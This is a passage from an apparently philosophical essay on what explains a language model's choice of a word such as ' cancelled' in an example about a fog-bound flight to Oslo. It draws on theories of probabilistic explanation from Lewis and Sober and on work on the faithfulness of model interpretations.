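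A sceptic could argue that a list of close alternatives explains nothing, because it just repeats the probabilities that need explaining. Hicks and Wilson's main argument, that a chance never explains an outcome directly, supports this view. If someone isolates an unstable atom and it decays, the isolation explains the decay, and the high chance of decay explains why the isolation counts as an explanation. One of their reasons is that causes are events, and a chance isn't an event. The equivalent claim about the Oslo step would be that the prompt, the weights and the decoder explain " cancelled", and the figure of 0.30 doesn't.

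A language model differs from the atom in one respect. Its probabilities are also numbers that the software calculates, stores and uses to pick the token. If someone changed the stored 0.30 to 0.10, the model would write " cancelled" less often, so the probabilities are among the causes of the word.

Lewis also accepts very weak information as explanatory. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" is almost empty, but it does exclude some possibilities, such as merchants secretly giving a real sleeping drug to everyone who takes opium. A list of close alternatives also excludes possibilities. It shows that " cancelled" wasn't a one-in-a-million result, and that the prompt didn't strongly favour it over " delayed" on balance. Lewis counts such negative information as part of an explanation. For example, if a CIA agent was present when a head of state dropped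 dead, it is informative to learn that the agent's presence was a coincidence.

A more moderate view is that the group explains the range of likely words but not which one was picked. The best argument for this view is that the scores are an effect of the prompt and a cause of the token. They explain why the decoder was likely to pick one of the three words, but not why the prompt led to those scores. Sober's urn shows how this can work even for an unlikely outcome. If 20% of the balls are green and 80% are red, the contents of the urn explain why someone drew a green ball rather than a purple one, but not why they drew a green ball rather than a red one.

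This seems the best account of what the group contributes under sampling. Under greedy choice, the scores also explain why one word was chosen over the others, because the decoder always takes the word with the highest score. But if the gap between the top scores is below the noise level, rounding may have determined which was highest, and rounding, like the random number used in sampling, isn't a reason found in the text.

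### Equal scores with different causes

The strictest view is that only an account of the internal computation explains a word choice, because different computations can produce the same scores. Suppose two models give the same probabilities at the Oslo step. One weighs the closed runway against the fact that fog usually lifts. The other ignores the first half of the sentence and reproduces how often each word followed "the flight to Oslo was" in its training text. "The closed runway made cancellation more likely" is true only of the first model, and we can't tell from the list of alternatives which model we have.

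Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identified a related assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two Oslo models violate it if we compare them only on this sentence. Sun and Toneva also experimented with six models that solve the same simple task with different algorithms. Matching outputs are therefore not enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

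The best reply is that many users need to know what the model would do if something changed, and they can test that without looking inside it. If the text says "Fog slowed traffic on the runway", the first model should shift towards " delayed" and the second shouldn't. Users can also swap " delayed" into the text and see whether the model still writes that the passengers rebook. Such tests can show someone who drafts travel notices with the model which details to check. If two models respond the same way to every change that could come up in this work, the differences in their computations don't matter in practice to that user.

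But nobody can test every change. A model might respond sensibly to fog and snow but ignore volcanic ash, and a good account of its computation might reveal the problem before a test does. Developers who want to alter the model also need to know how it works. For example, weakening the part that responds to "closed" would change the first model's choice but not the second's.

These are good reasons to study the computation, but they don't show that only the computation can explain a word choice. For Lewis, explaining an event means giving information about its causal history, and every real explanation leaves out most of that history. He thinks each piece of information is still worth having and may lead to more. He also says an explanation can be bad because it gives people more than they can take in, as a printout of every multiplication in the model would. Even that printout would stop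 at the scores, so if the model sampled the word, the printout would leave out the random draw that selected it.

Jacovi and Goldberg later argued, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, that the faithfulness requirement is vague and incomplete. An explanation can correctly identify the words a classifier used and still give people the wrong idea of why those words mattered. A list of close alternatives taken from the saved scores has a similar weakness. It is faithful to the scores, but readers can easily add an untested story about fog and runways.

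### The answers for the Oslo step

**Why one of these three words rather than any other?** The group's 82% explains why the decoder was likely to pick one of the three words. If the question is why those words scored so high, a sceptic could fairly object that the 82% only restates it. Answering that question takes attribution, or an account of how the model processed the fog, the runway and the grammar. On all three views, there may be a good reason here, but the views differ on how much of it the group provides.

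**Why " cancelled" rather than " delayed"?** The group shows only that the two words were almost equally likely. An account of the computation can explain the gap of 0.07, but under sampling the choice between them was random. If "closed" strongly favored one word and "Fog" the other, the text contained reasons for each word but none for why " cancelled" was chosen over " delayed". Under greedy choice, asking why the model preferred " cancelled" presupposes a real preference. Sober notes that a question with a false presupposition has no answer and that we should reject it, which is the right response here if the gap is below the noise level.

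Once someone recognizes " cancelled" and " canceled" as spellings of one word, the group shows that the model's choice of " cancelled" doesn't affect what the text says about the flight. The Oslo sentence has no other spelling clues, so any stable preference is probably caused by habits the model learned in training rather than by anything in this text.

The table adds the question that most readers probably have in mind, which is about the claim and not the token.

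| Question | What the group alone answers | What must be added | When no reason exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why one of the three words rather than any other? | They had 82% of the probability. | What in the prompt raised their scores, by attribution and edits | If the draw had produced a word outside the group, nothing in the text would explain why that word beat the three. |
| Why " cancelled" rather than " delayed"? | They were almost equally likely. | The noise level, the contributions for and against each word, and the random number | Under sampling, there is no reason why this draw favoured " cancelled". Under greedy choice, there is none if the gap is below the noise level. |
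| Why " cancelled" rather than " canceled"? | Both spellings were likely. | A check that they mean the same, and a search for spelling clues in the prompt | The prompt has no spelling clues, or the gap is below the noise level. |
| Why does the text say the flight was cancelled rather than delayed? | Nothing, until someone sorts the tokens by meaning. The totals are then 0.54 and 0.28. | What in the prompt favours cancellation in either spelling | The prompt may explain why cancellation was more likely, but not why a particular draw produced it. |
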